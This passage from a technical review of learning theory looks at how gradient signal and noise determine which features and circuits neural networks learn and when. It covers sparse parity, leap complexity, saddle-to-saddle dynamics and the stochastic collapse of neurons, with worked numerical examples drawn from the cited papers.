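| Size of mean gradient, relevant bit | 0.0398 | 0.000402 |
| Size of mean gradient, irrelevant bit | 0.0004 | 0.000012 |
| Noise on one example | 0.706 | 0.707 |
| Examples for a ratio of 1 | 315 | 3.1 million |
| Examples that suffice to pick out every relevant bit in 99% of trials | about 20,000 | about 200 million |

A ratio of 1 is not enough to identify the relevant bits. With 315 examples and k = 2, noise alone gives about 31 of the 99 irrelevant weights a gradient larger than the signal. Barak and colleagues prove that if the error on every weight is less than half the gap, the k largest gradients are exactly those of the relevant bits. The last row of the table applies this condition, assuming normally distributed noise. The gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed grows as n^(k−1), times a logarithmic factor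 because the condition must hold for every weight at once.

The signal in this simple neuron is fairly close to the limit set by the gradient-variance bound. The whole signal has length 0.056 for k = 2, where the bound is 0.10, and 0.0008 for k = 4, where the bound is 0.0035. No other network with the same output-gradient size could have an average signal more than about twice as large for k = 2, or about four times as large for k = 4.

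The argument needs an even k because of a symmetry. Flipping every bit reverses the majority vote but leaves the product of an even number of bits unchanged, so the correlation between the two is zero. If k is odd and at least 3, both k − 1 and k + 1 are even, so every weight has a mean gradient of zero and the neuron gets no signal at initialization, however many examples are used. The symmetry comes from this neuron and its initial weights rather than from parity itself. A bias that moves the neuron's threshold far enough from zero would break it, and Barak and colleagues successfully trained many networks on 3-bit parities.

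### What the parity theorems assume

Barak and colleagues extend the single-neuron argument to a two-layer ReLU network. They prove that it learns any k-bit parity if k is even, n is odd and sufficiently large, the initial weights are +1 or −1 at random, and every minibatch contains at least about n^k examples. With minibatches that large, a single gradient step separates the relevant bits from the rest. The proof sets weight decay so high on this first step that it erases the initial weights and leaves only the gradient. After that, only the output layer trains. The minibatches must be about n times larger than identifying the bits requires, because small errors on all the irrelevant weights add up in the neuron's sum.

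The theorem relies on a true signal-to-noise ratio, since it requires minibatches large enough to push the noise well below the gap. Barak and colleagues' experiments also succeeded with uniform and Gaussian initial weights, and with minibatches as small as one example. The theorem doesn't cover these cases. Extending it would require lower bounds on the Fourier coefficients of functions other than majority, and few are known. The gaps they measured in trained networks were within a small constant factor of the majority values. These gaps also tended to grow during training, which the theory does not explain.

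The whole of training can be analysed for an idealised network. This network divides the bits into k groups of n/k, with one relevant bit in each group, takes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the sums together. The population gradient is exactly zero on every irrelevant weight. On a relevant weight, it is proportional to the product of the other relevant weights, so each one grows faster as the others grow. With a suitable learning-rate schedule, SGD provably works on this network with any minibatch size, in about (n/k)^(2k−1) steps.

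Even without noise, the same network spends most of its training with almost no improvement in accuracy. If k = 3 and all weights start at 1, the relevant weights follow v = 1/(1 − t) and become infinite at t = 1. But the network's error depends on how v compares with the combined effect of the irrelevant bits in the same group. With 100 bits per group, v has to reach about 3.5 before the error falls from 50% to 49%, which takes about 70% of the total time. With 10,000 bits per group, the same drop takes about 97% of the total time. A signal that grows faster as it gets larger can therefore produce a long plateau, so a plateau is not evidence that a signal is slowly emerging from noise.

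### Starting from a weak signal

The Fourier gap describes the gradient at the start of training, but predicting learning time requires following the signal as the weights change. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) does this for problems with a single hidden direction in N dimensions. In one example, the target output is f(a·v), where a is a random input, v is the hidden direction and f is a known function. A neuron with its own direction x has to learn v, using each example once.

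Progress depends on the correlation m = x·v, which is 0 when the directions are perpendicular and 1 when they match. A random start gives a correlation of about 1/√N. The information exponent k is the order of the first nonzero derivative of the population loss at m = 0. If k is 1, the loss slopes towards the answer from a perpendicular start. If k is 3, the loss is nearly flat there, and the slope grows as m². The exponent is 1 for a linear function or a ReLU, 2 for f(x) = x², and 3 for f(x) = x³ − 3x. For x³ alone, k is 1. Subtracting 3x makes the task much harder because it removes the only component that gives the loss a slope at m = 0.

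Each step changes the correlation by approximately

(δ/N)(c·m^(k−1) − ξ),

where δ sets the step size, c is a constant and ξ is noise of roughly constant size. At the start, m is about 1/√N, so the ratio of signal to noise in one step is about N^(−(k−1)/2). This has the same form as the Fourier gap. The crossover time (σ/μ)² is then about N^(k−1) steps. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that this is the right number for k of 3 or more, up to logarithmic factors and under a condition on the step size. For k = 2 the answer is about N log N. For k = 1 it is about N, even though the signal along v is already as large as the noise, because the neuron also has to average out noise in the other N − 1 directions.

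Noise limits the step size δ. After T steps, the accumulated noise in m is about δ√T/N, which must stay below the starting correlation of 1/√N, or the neuron loses its initial alignment. Without noise, m would take about N^(k/2)/δ steps to grow. The noise stays below the limit for that long only if δ is at most about N^(1−k/2), so learning takes at least about N^(k−1) steps. For N = 10,000 and k = 3, a noise-free learner with δ = 1 would need about a million steps, while SGD is limited to δ = 0.01 and needs about 100 million.

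The speed test proposed earlier enlarges the minibatches to see whether a circuit forms sooner. If the test uses one fixed learning rate, it could miss a real effect of noise. In this model, halving the noise cuts the number of steps to a quarter, but only if the experimenter also quadruples the learning rate. If the learning rate was already low enough and stays fixed, the learning time depends on the signal alone.

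*Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) analyses the case where the step size is not reduced in this way. Noise then lengthens the neuron's weight vector, while the loss pulls it back. When the information exponent is 3 or more and the correlation is near zero, the same pull acts on the component along the hidden direction and outweighs the signal, so the correlation fluctuates around zero without growing. When the exponent is 2, the correlation can grow or shrink back, and for f(x) = x² the outcome depends on the step size and the amount of label noise.

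When k is 2 or more, the neuron uses nearly all the examples in the search phase, where it first acquires a noticeable correlation. After that, it needs only about N more examples, whatever k is. Ben Arous and colleagues illustrate this with N = 3,000. They gave a randomly initialized neuron 300,000 examples for f(x) = x² and 90 million for f(x) = x³ − 3x. Both versions converged rapidly from a starting correlation of 0.5, in runs of 1.5 million examples. These runs also stayed close to the noise-free path, whereas runs from random starts differed widely from one another during the search. A forecast of when a feature appears may therefore be imprecise for an individual run, even with the right ratio.

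### Learning one feature can create the signal for the next

Most tasks contain more than one feature, and learning one can change the signal on the others. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two targets on n random bits:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

and the single product x₁x₂x₃x₄.

The staircase function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ and the single product x₁x₂x₃x₄ depend on the same four bits. The single product is a 4-bit parity, and it gives each relevant weight a signal of order n^(−3/2). In the staircase, each term adds one bit to the term before it, and the term x₁ gives the first weight a large signal immediately.

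The neuron from the parity calculation illustrates the first two stairs. Let n = 101 and the target be x₁ + x₁x₂, with all weights starting at 1. The mean gradient has size 0.54 on weight 1, 0.04 on weight 2 and 0.0004 on each of the others, so weight 1 grows first. The signal on weight 2 comes from the term x₁x₂ and depends on how well bit 1 predicts whether the neuron is active. At the start, bit 1 is only one of 101 equally weighted inputs. Once weight 1 has grown to 11, with the others still at 1, bit 1 usually determines whether the neuron is active, and the signal on weight 2 rises to 0.36. The number of examples needed for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 on weight 2 falls from about 680 to about 7.

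Leap complexity generalises this calculation to targets written as a sum of products of bits. When the products are placed in some order, each one adds a number of bits that have not appeared in an earlier product. The largest of these numbers is the biggest jump the network has to make in that order, and the leap is the smallest such jump over all orders. The staircase has a leap of 1, because each term adds one bit. The product x₁x₂x₃x₄ has a leap of 4, because the network has to find all four bits at once.

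Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD with fresh examples needs about n^(L−1) steps for a leap L of 2 or more, and about n steps for a leap of 1. Each bit the network has already learned contributes a constant factor to the signal, while each additional unknown bit shrinks it by a factor of about √n. When a term has L unknown bits, the weight of any one of them therefore gets a signal of about n^(−(L−1)/2). The number of steps scales as the inverse square of this signal, which gives n^(L−1) for leaps of 2 or more.

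Abbe and colleagues tested the idea on a 300-neuron network with 100 input bits. The target was the sum of four products, containing the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The products successively add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits, and the error fell in stages, with plateaus that they describe as lasting about n, n³, n³ and n⁴ steps. Adding an easier term to a target can therefore make a hard one much faster to learn. A product of eight bits alone takes about n⁷ steps to learn. If the target also includes the product of the first four, the leap drops to 4 and learning takes about n³ steps. The networks mentioned earlier that learned 4-bit and 8-bit parities on the way to a 16-bit one fit this pattern.

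A ranking made at the start can therefore be badly wrong about later features. A forecaster would have to measure the ratio again after each feature forms, or know which features depend on which.

The general statement remains a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues prove a version for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and a particular class of targets, training the layers separately and restricting the size of the weights. Their proof of step-by-step learning also requires each jump to be at least as large as the one before. The conjecture excludes some exceptional combinations of coefficients, for which even a staircase cannot be learned in about n steps. The theory also assumes fresh examples at every step, so it leaves out sample noise. Abbe and colleagues expect a network that reuses a fixed training set to need fewer distinct examples, about n^(L/2), but have not proved this.

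### When features differ only in strength

In other tasks the features don't build on each other, but some are stronger than others. Networks that start from very small weights often learn such features one at a time, and the loss alternates between plateaus and sudden drops. Theorists call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead to lower loss. Near a saddle the gradient is small, so the network changes slowly until one feature has grown enough to move it away from the saddle.

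Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe this process neuron by neuron in two-layer networks. They treat each neuron as either dormant, with weights too small to affect the output, or active. A dormant neuron's utility is the average product of its output and the error that the active neurons leave uncorrected. Its direction changes quickly towards higher utility, while its length grows more slowly, at a rate of

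κ × (length)^(κ−1) × utility,

in suitable units of time. The number κ describes how the neuron's output grows with its weights when they are small. It is 2 for a linear neuron with one incoming and one outgoing layer, and 3 if the neuron squares its input. The first neuron to reach a length of about 1 becomes active. The active neurons then adjust until they have reduced the loss as far as they can, which changes the remaining error and so the utility of every dormant neuron. The cycle repeats until no useful neurons remain.

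Utility measures signal, since it is computed from averages over the whole data distribution. But which neuron wins also depends on the neurons' initial lengths. Suppose two neurons start with length 0.001 and have constant utilities of 1 and 0.8. With κ = 2, the stronger reaches length 1 after about 3.5 units of time and the weaker after 4.3. The weaker would win if it started about four times as long as the stronger. With κ = 3, it would need to start only 25% longer. In networks with squaring neurons, modest differences in initial weights can therefore decide which neuron wins, even when another neuron has a stronger signal.

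In linear networks, this theory reproduces the known result that features appear in order of their singular values, which measure the strength of the separate patterns linking inputs to answers. In a simplified transformer that learns to do linear regression from examples in its input, attention heads learn the directions in which the inputs vary most, starting with the direction of greatest variation. For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues encode each number using waves of different frequencies, and the network learns these frequencies in decreasing order of strength. The minimum wait for each frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so a frequency half as strong has a minimum wait eight times as long.

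This result requires every frequency to have a different strength. The usual encoding for modular addition gives each number its own input, which makes all frequencies equally strong. Signal strength then cannot be used to rank the frequencies, so something else, such as the initial weights, has to break the tie. Competition between frequencies therefore needs separate experiments.

Kunin and colleagues prove that, for one simple kind of linear network, their procedure matches gradient descent as the initial weights approach zero. They have no proof for other networks, but their simulations show close agreement. They also note that the loss on natural images often falls smoothly even when the initial weights are very small, possibly because many neurons become active at nearly the same time.

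### Where the signal and the ratio disagree

The theory of alternating gradient flows contains no noise, so it can't show whether noise would change the learning order. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adds SGD noise to a network whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights. The network learns to copy a target made of several independent patterns, or modes. Each mode has a strength s in the target and a current strength w in the network. In a two-layer network without noise, w grows at a rate of 2(s − w)w. Starting from w = 0.001, a mode with s = 2 is half learned after 1.9 units of time, and one with s = 1 after 3.5.

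With noise, the modes still appeared in order of strength, although SGD usually took longer than full gradient descent. Ranking the modes by signal-to-noise ratio would not predict this order. If the network's modes line up with the target's and the labels contain no errors, the gradient of one example along a mode is proportional to (s − w)z², where z is the size of the input along that mode. For a normally distributed input with variance 1, z² has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the signal is proportional to s − w and the noise to √2 × (s − w). The remaining error, s − w, cancels from the ratio, which for a minibatch of b examples is √(b/2) for every mode throughout training. The signal does predict the order, because it is larger for stronger modes.

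Corlouer and colleagues also show that the noise along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned it, and propose using this peak to predict when learning will finish. When there is no label noise, however, the signal and the noise are proportional, so both peak at the same point and the noise provides no information beyond the signal.

Label noise changes the calculation. If the errors in the labels have variance σ², the squared ratio for one example becomes

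(s − w)²/(2(s − w)² + σ²).

At the start of training, when w is close to zero and σ² = 1, this ratio is 0.44 for a mode with s = 2 and 0.33 for one with s = 1. The stronger mode now has both the higher ratio and the larger signal, so both predictors give the right order and an experiment of this kind could not distinguish them.

Across these results, noise mostly determines how many examples learning takes, while differences in signal determine which feature comes first.

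| Result | What predicts the order or identity of features | What predicts the learning time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-variance bound (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues) | No prediction | Signal bound alone; proving failure also requires imprecise gradients |
| Fourier gap (Barak and colleagues) | Difference in signal between bits | Ratio of the gap to the noise |
| Information exponent (Ben Arous and colleagues) | Only one feature | Signal-to-noise ratio, through the largest usable step size |
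| Leap complexity (Abbe and colleagues) | Which features create signal for others | Signal-to-noise ratio at each jump |
| Alternating gradient flows (Kunin and colleagues) | Signal and initial weights | Signal and initial weights |
| Deep linear networks (Corlouer and colleagues) | Signal; without label noise the ratio is equal for all modes | Signal, with some slowing from noise |

In parity, the per-example noise is almost identical on every weight, so ranking bits by signal or by signal-to-noise ratio gives the same order. To distinguish the two predictors, an experimenter needs features whose noise varies independently of their signal. The experimenter could, for example, add label errors only to the examples that depend on one feature.

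## Theory of when noise shuts neurons down

Noise slows learning, and under some conditions it also drives all of a neuron's weights to zero, so the neuron takes part in no circuit.

### Weights that SGD cannot move

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, define an invariant set as a region of weight space that SGD can never leave once it is inside, whatever the minibatches, the minibatch size or the learning rate. The simplest case is a neuron whose incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. Suppose a network has a single neuron and outputs uwx for an input x, where w is the incoming weight and u the outgoing one. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradients from one example are

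−(y − uwx)·u·x on w, and −(y − uwx)·w·x on u.

Each gradient contains the other weight as a factor. If both weights are zero, both gradients are zero on every example, so neither signal nor noise can move the neuron. The same is true in larger networks if the neuron outputs zero when its input is zero, as ReLU neurons do.

Parameter settings in which two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights form another invariant set. The two neurons receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one neuron. Stochastic collapse is the process in which gradient noise draws a network towards sets of either kind.

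Near an invariant set, the noise shrinks in proportion to the distance from the set, so a weight that comes close can stay there. Earlier calculations assumed noise of a fixed size, which would push a weight away from zero.

### The threshold for collapse

Noise proportional to a weight's size tends to shrink the weight. If one step raises it by 50% and the next lowers it by 50%, the weight ends at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original size, even though the two percentage changes average to zero.

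Chen and colleagues model this with geometric Brownian motion. A weight θ grows at a rate m and receives noise of v times its own size:

dθ = mθ dt + vθ dB,

where dB is a random increment with variance dt. Time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. A small fractional change z alters the logarithm of θ by about z − z²/2. Over one unit of time, the fractional changes add up to m on average, and their squares add up to v². The logarithm therefore drifts at a rate of

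m − v²/2.

As with a steady gradient, the drift eventually outgrows the random part, so the weight shrinks to zero if m is less than v²/2.

With m = 0.1 and v = 0.5, v²/2 is 0.125, which is greater than m, so the neuron dies. Making the minibatch four times larger cuts v² to a quarter, which lowers v²/2 to about 0.031, and the neuron survives.

| | Original minibatch | Four times larger |
|---|---|---|
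| Noise, v | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| v²/2 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Drift of the logarithm, m − v²/2 | −0.025 | 0.069 |
| Median size after 100 units of time (start = 1) | 0.08 | about 970 |
| Runs in which the weight has shrunk by then | 69% | 0.3% |

Collapse can be slow. With the original minibatch, after 100 units of time 31% of weights are still larger than they were at the start, and after 1,600 units 2% are. The average weight over all runs even grows, at the rate m, because the weight becomes enormous in a few of them. In a real network, growth stops once the neuron has reduced the error.

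The threshold can also be written in terms of measurable gradients. Suppose one example's gradient on a small weight is −hθ, where h has mean μ and standard deviation ρ across examples. Then m = μ and v² = ηρ²/b, where η is the learning rate and b the minibatch size. The weight collapses if

μ/ρ² < η/(2b).

The left side is the mean divided by the variance, not the signal-to-noise ratio μ/ρ. A weight with μ = 0.1 and ρ = 1 has the same ratio as one with μ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1. If η = 0.3 and each step uses one example, the first weight collapses and the second grows, although the first has the stronger signal. Forecasting which neurons survive therefore requires the learning rate and the absolute size of the noise as well as the ratio. The relevant noise is minibatch noise, or label noise that changes at every step. Without either, any small weight with a positive growth rate would grow.

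A weight can collapse to zero even if it doesn't start near zero. Chen and colleagues simulated a weight whose loss has two minima, at about +1.2 and −1.2, and a local maximum at zero. With little noise, the weight settled near one of the minima. Once v exceeded the predicted threshold of about 1.7, the weight collapsed to the maximum at zero.

### Weak features and large early learning rates

Chen and colleagues also solve the case of a two-layer linear network that learns several modes. They add fresh label noise with variance ζ² at every step. A mode of strength s collapses if

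s < ηζ²/2.

Suppose ηζ² = 1. A mode with s = 0.3 is never learned, though it would be without noise. A mode with s = 2 is still learned, but its most likely strength in the network is 0.5. The noise is the same for every mode, so ranking modes by signal still gives the right order, and the noise determines how much signal a mode needs to be learned. The theory can therefore predict which features form at all, which the noise-free theories can't. The solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the initial weights and the noise both line up with the modes.

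Networks often generalise better if training continues at a large learning rate after the loss stops improving, then switches to a smaller one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to stochastic collapse. A large learning rate raises the threshold, so more weak modes collapse, and these modes often fit accidental patterns in the training set. The longer this phase lasts, the closer the collapsed modes' weights get to zero. After the switch, the threshold falls and some of these modes start to grow again, but the weak ones may not have time to recover.

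In the worked example, the median weight falls to e⁻¹⁰ of its original size in 400 units of time. If the learning rate then drops tenfold, v² falls to 0.025 and the logarithm of the median weight rises at 0.0875 per unit. Recovery takes about 114 units, but because each step now covers a tenth as much time, recovery takes nearly three times as many steps as the collapse did.

To test this, Chen and colleagues trained image classifiers at a learning rate of 0.1 and switched to 0.01 at various points after accuracy had levelled off. Networks that switched later had fewer independent neurons at the time of the switch and reached higher final accuracy. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that losing neurons caused the improvement.

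### Evidence from trained networks

Chen and colleagues found large groups of neurons with nearly identical weights in two types of trained image classifier, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Although they sorted the neurons only by incoming weights, the same groups appeared in the outgoing weights. They then counted independent neurons, leaving out those with very small weights and counting each group of near-identical neurons as one. Raising the learning rate or adding label noise usually left fewer independent neurons.

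The learning-rate result does not isolate the effect of noise, because these networks also had weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9. The momentum multiplies the total effect of each gradient by about ten. At a learning rate of 0.01, weight decay alone would shrink a neuron that received no gradient to about 0.7% of its size in 100,000 steps, and a higher learning rate would shrink it faster. Changing the minibatch size is a cleaner test because it changes the noise but not the decay per step. The theory predicts that larger minibatches will preserve more neurons, but Chen and colleagues found that minibatch size affected the number of independent neurons in complex ways.

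### Phase diagrams

*Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives an exact threshold for when a weight collapses to zero, which also holds for large steps. If each step multiplies the weight by 1 + ηh, the weight goes to zero exactly when the average of log|1 + ηh| is negative. The paper then calls zero probabilistically stable, meaning that the probability of the weight being more than any given distance from zero goes to zero. A criterion based on the weight's average size would miss the collapse, because a few runs in which the weight becomes enormous keep the average high.

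One of their examples is the neuron uwx near zero, where each step adds η·xy·w to u and η·xy·u to w. Each step therefore multiplies the sum u + w by 1 + η·xy and the difference u − w by 1 − η·xy. Suppose xy is 1 for half the examples and −0.8 for the rest. Its average is 0.1, so u and w should grow with the same sign. But at η = 0.5, one step on each kind of example multiplies the sum by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 and the difference by 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7, so both shrink and the neuron collapses. Other learning rates give other outcomes, or phases.

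| Learning rate | u + w | u − w | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | grows | shrinks | neuron learns the right sign |
| 0.25 to 1.46 | shrinks | shrinks | neuron collapses |
| 1.46 to 1.71 | shrinks | grows | neuron learns the wrong sign |
| Above 1.71 | grows | grows | training is unstable |

With four examples per minibatch, collapse begins at a learning rate of about 0.89 instead of 0.25.

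Ziyin and colleagues tested their theory on two-layer networks with 200 inputs, drawing new inputs and new noise at every step. The weight matrices lost independent directions close to the boundary the team had calculated. This comes closer to testing the ratio than counting neurons after training does. But their noise setting also weakened the signal, so the clearest evidence comes from varying the learning rate. Experiments with ResNet-18 gave similar phase diagrams whether label errors changed at every step or stayed fixed. Under strong label noise, the networks generalised best near the boundary.

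A low gradient signal-to-noise ratio can also stop learning without removing neurons. In *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025) trained one weight matrix in a small network to match a known target. They varied the size of the initial weights and η/b, which acts like a temperature. Training succeeded when both were small. Large initial weights made it extremely slow, and a high η/b made noise dominate. They place the boundary of the noisy phase where a multiple of η/b equals the signal-to-noise ratio, which is, as before, a mean divided by a variance. In the noisy phase, the weights spread out and grew instead of shrinking to zero. They measured the ratio at the end of training, so their boundary describes finished runs and does not forecast new ones.

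### Noise in many directions

A neuron usually has many incoming weights, which makes collapse harder. Noise perpendicular to a vector always lengthens it, just as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than either of the other sides. If a set of k weights receives equal, independent noise in every direction, the logarithm of its length drifts at a rate of

m + (k − 2)v²/2.

For k = 1, this is the earlier formula. With m = 0.1 and v = 0.5, the rate is −0.025 for one weight, 0.1 for two and 0.225 for three. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) reaches the same conclusion in a more general analysis. Uniform noise alone can trap weights only when there is a single direction. With two or more, the mean gradient or weight decay has to pull them inwards.

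*Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar balance for whole layers, in which noise expands a layer's activity and weight decay contracts it. The calculation tracks average squared activity, which can grow even while most weights shrink, so it doesn't rule out collapse.

Real gradient noise is not uniform and may be concentrated in a few directions. The calculated boundary for the networks with 200 inputs was fairly accurate even though it treated each direction separately. It is still unclear how often noise alone removes neurons from large networks.

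### Training without repeated data

*Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence that noise matters little. It compares training that repeats a limited dataset with online training, which uses each example only once. The tests included ResNet-18 on a synthetic set of five million images and GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter language model, on web text. With repeated data, runs with larger minibatches improved faster at first but often ended with worse test performance than the noisier runs with smaller minibatches. In online training, larger minibatches did better at every number of steps.

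Vyas and colleagues propose that noisy online training follows roughly the same "golden path" as noise-free training, only more slowly. To test this, they trained with small minibatches and then reduced the noise by switching to large ones. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used large minibatches from the start, sometimes with a delay. If noise had led the network to a different kind of solution, the loss should not have dropped to that curve when the noise was reduced.

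They also compared predictions in one image experiment, where they raised the minibatch size from 32 to 512 after 1,500 of 12,000 steps. The run's predictions soon matched those of a low-noise run at least as closely as two low-noise runs with different seeds matched each other.

This is good evidence about what a network computes, but weaker evidence about its circuits. Comparing predictions would not distinguish two modular-addition networks that computed the same answers with different Fourier frequencies. Vyas and colleagues say that a simple version of their hypothesis fails for the weights, partly because some neurons are dead and neurons can swap places. Noise could therefore change which neurons a network uses while barely affecting its output.

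### A race between neurons

Unused neurons can also arise without any noise. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, analyses networks with one layer of ReLU neurons that learn to sort inputs into two classes. Each neuron's incoming weights turn towards a direction that helps with the task. While the error is still large, the product of the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weights grows approximately as

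exp(g·cos δ·t),

where g is the strength of the mean gradient and δ is the angle between the incoming weights and their target direction. Suppose two neurons start with the same length, one with cos δ = 0.9 and the other with cos δ = 0.5. When gt reaches 10, the first is e⁴, or about 55, times as large. The leading neurons then reduce the error, which weakens the gradient for all neurons that share the same target direction. The slower ones remain small because there is little left for them to learn.

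Pinson trained a network of 250 neurons on 200 greyscale images, starting from very small weights. A neuron's initial angle to its target predicted much of its final size, and the angles after 500 steps, before the loss fell, predicted very well which neurons would become largest. Merging neurons that pointed the same way reduced the network to 150 neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1%. With more typical initial weights, merging did affect the loss, but the early angle still correlated with final size.

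These experiments support the initial weights and the direction of the gradient signal as alternatives to the signal-to-noise ratio for predicting which circuits form. They do not show that noise is irrelevant, because Pinson trained with minibatches and did not vary the noise separately.

Unused neurons should stay near their initial size if they lost a race, but their weights should keep shrinking towards zero if stochastic collapse shut them down. Weight decay can also shrink neurons that receive little gradient, so an experiment to distinguish the two explanations would have to run without it.

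### When noise could matter

Differences in learning rate and minibatch size could explain much of the disagreement. Collapse depends on the ratio of learning rate to minibatch size, η/b, and Pinson used a learning rate of only 0.001. At that rate, noise would affect only neurons with very slow growth or very noisy gradients, and the race would determine the outcome among the others. Vyas and colleagues may also have stayed below the threshold for most useful neurons in their noisier image runs, but they did not measure growth rates and noise for individual neurons.

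Collapse can help when a network passes over a small dataset many times, because some weak features reflect only sample noise and removing them can improve performance on new data. When every example is new, a weak feature with a consistent signal is real, so removing it raises the loss. If the minibatches then grow, neurons that have not shrunk too far can recover, so a partial, temporary collapse is compatible with the return to the golden path.

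Noise can still do harm when the training data is fresh. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a network of two ReLU neurons trained on new examples at every step. A first task with weight decay makes the neurons point in nearly the same direction, and a second task requires them to separate. If the angle between them is δ radians, one is active and the other inactive on only a fraction δ/π of examples. Only these rare examples push the neurons apart, while on all the others weight decay draws them closer together.

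The population gradient includes the rare examples, so it predicts that the neurons will separate, but SGD may never draw one before the angle becomes too small. In one simulation, the first task lasted 400 units of time, with a learning rate of 0.001, minibatches of 16 and weight decay of 0.05. Without noise, the neurons separated after about 34 units of the second task. In four runs with SGD, none of the rare examples appeared and the neurons stayed together. The signal-to-noise ratio could reveal this problem. The average push and its variance both shrink in proportion to δ, so the squared ratio for one example also shrinks in proportion to δ.

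Zhao and colleagues also prove that SGD recovers as the population gradient predicts if the first task has a fixed length and the learning rate is small enough. For a given learning rate, the minibatch size needed for recovery grows exponentially with the length of the first task. The failure therefore requires long training with weight decay and then a change of task. The online experiments of Vyas and colleagues did not include this sequence.

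An experiment could separate these explanations by starting many runs from the same initial weights, without weight decay, and varying only the minibatch size. The experimenter would estimate μ/ρ² for each neuron early in training and predict that the neuron will collapse if this ratio is below η/(2b). If the threshold is right, some neurons should shrink far below their initial size with small minibatches but grow with large ones. If the race between neurons determines which ones grow, the same neurons should stay near their initial size at every minibatch size.

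## Experiments on sparse parity

The parity theorems cover only special initial weights or very large minibatches, so Barak and colleagues also trained about 100 million small networks to find out how widely gradient descent succeeds and whether it makes progress before the error falls.

### Random search or steady progress

The inputs had 10, 20 or 30 bits, and the label depended on k of them, where k was 2, 3 or 4. The experiments covered 15 architectures. Six had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, eight had a single neuron whose output rises and falls repeatedly as its input grows, and one multiplied k weighted sums together. The experiments also varied the type of initial weights, the loss function and the minibatch size, which ranged from 1 to 1,024 new examples. For every combination of these settings, at least one of four learning rates gave perfect accuracy within 100,000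 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Transformers also learned the task, but less reliably, and only with minibatches of at least 16.

In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. Three findings count against the explanation that noise moved the weights around at random until they happened to hit on the right bits, though that would produce the same pattern.

In the experiments, the number of steps grew as n to a power proportional to k, so parities of fewer bits were much faster to learn. Nothing in the networks or their initial weights favoured small subsets. A random search over all subsets of 30 bits would take about as long for any k, because it always has about a billion candidates.

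Barak and colleagues repeated one setup a million times, and no run finished in far fewer steps than the median. By contrast, with n = 50 and k = 3, a search that guessed one of the 19,600 subsets at each step would succeed within 1,000 steps in about 5% of runs. The result rules out this kind of search, as well as a random search restricted to small subsets.

Success times depended far more on the initial weights than on which examples the network saw. Runs that started from the same weights but used different minibatches had similar loss curves, while runs from different initial weights varied widely. The initial weights determine the population gradient at the start, so this result is compatible with forecasts based on the signal, the signal-to-noise ratio or the weights themselves. It doesn't show that noise is unimportant, because every run in the comparison used minibatches of 128 examples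 and so had a similar amount of noise.

Runs with label errors give some evidence about noise. By the earlier calculation, getting 49% of the labels wrong makes the signal 50 times weaker and leaves the noise about the same, so the crossover time (σ/μ)² becomes 2,500 times longer. If only the signal mattered, learning would take about 50 times as many steps at any minibatch size. Barak and colleagues found that networks with 100 hidden neurons still learned a 3-bit parity of 50 bits at this error rate. The networks needed far more steps when labels were noisy and minibatches were small, which suggests that noise does slow learning. However, each setting had only five seeds, and nobody fitted a formula to the times. The team also found that, with clean labels, networks converged more slowly when minibatches were larger than 32, but didn't specify whether this meant more steps or more computing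 time.

### Progress before the error falls

To look for progress during the plateau, Barak and colleagues measured the Fourier gap. They calculated the population gradient by averaging over every possible input, which is feasible only for short inputs, and subtracted the largest gradient on an irrelevant bit from the largest on a relevant one. A positive gap means that at least one relevant bit has a larger gradient than every irrelevant bit. The gaps mentioned earlier, comparable to those for the majority vote, included those of ReLU neurons with random initial weights and 15 input bits. In ten runs of a neuron with a sine-wave output, the gap was positive from the start and grew during training.

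The gap measures only signal, but ranking a single neuron's incoming weights by signal gives the same order as ranking them by signal-to-noise ratio. On one example, the gradient on incoming weight i is δxᵢ, where δ is the same for all of that neuron's weights. Since xᵢ is +1 or −1, the squared gradient is δ² for every weight, so a weight with a larger mean gradient has a smaller variance. Parity experiments can therefore distinguish the two predictors only by comparing different neurons or by changing the noise.

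A second measure, the largest change in any weight since the start of training, is closer to an accumulated signal-to-noise ratio, because steady drift eventually outgrows noise. For the earlier neuron with 101 inputs and k = 2, trained with minibatches of 32, the drift on a relevant weight equals the typical noise after about 10 steps. After about 75 steps, it exceeds the largest movement that noise alone would produce among the 99 irrelevant weights.

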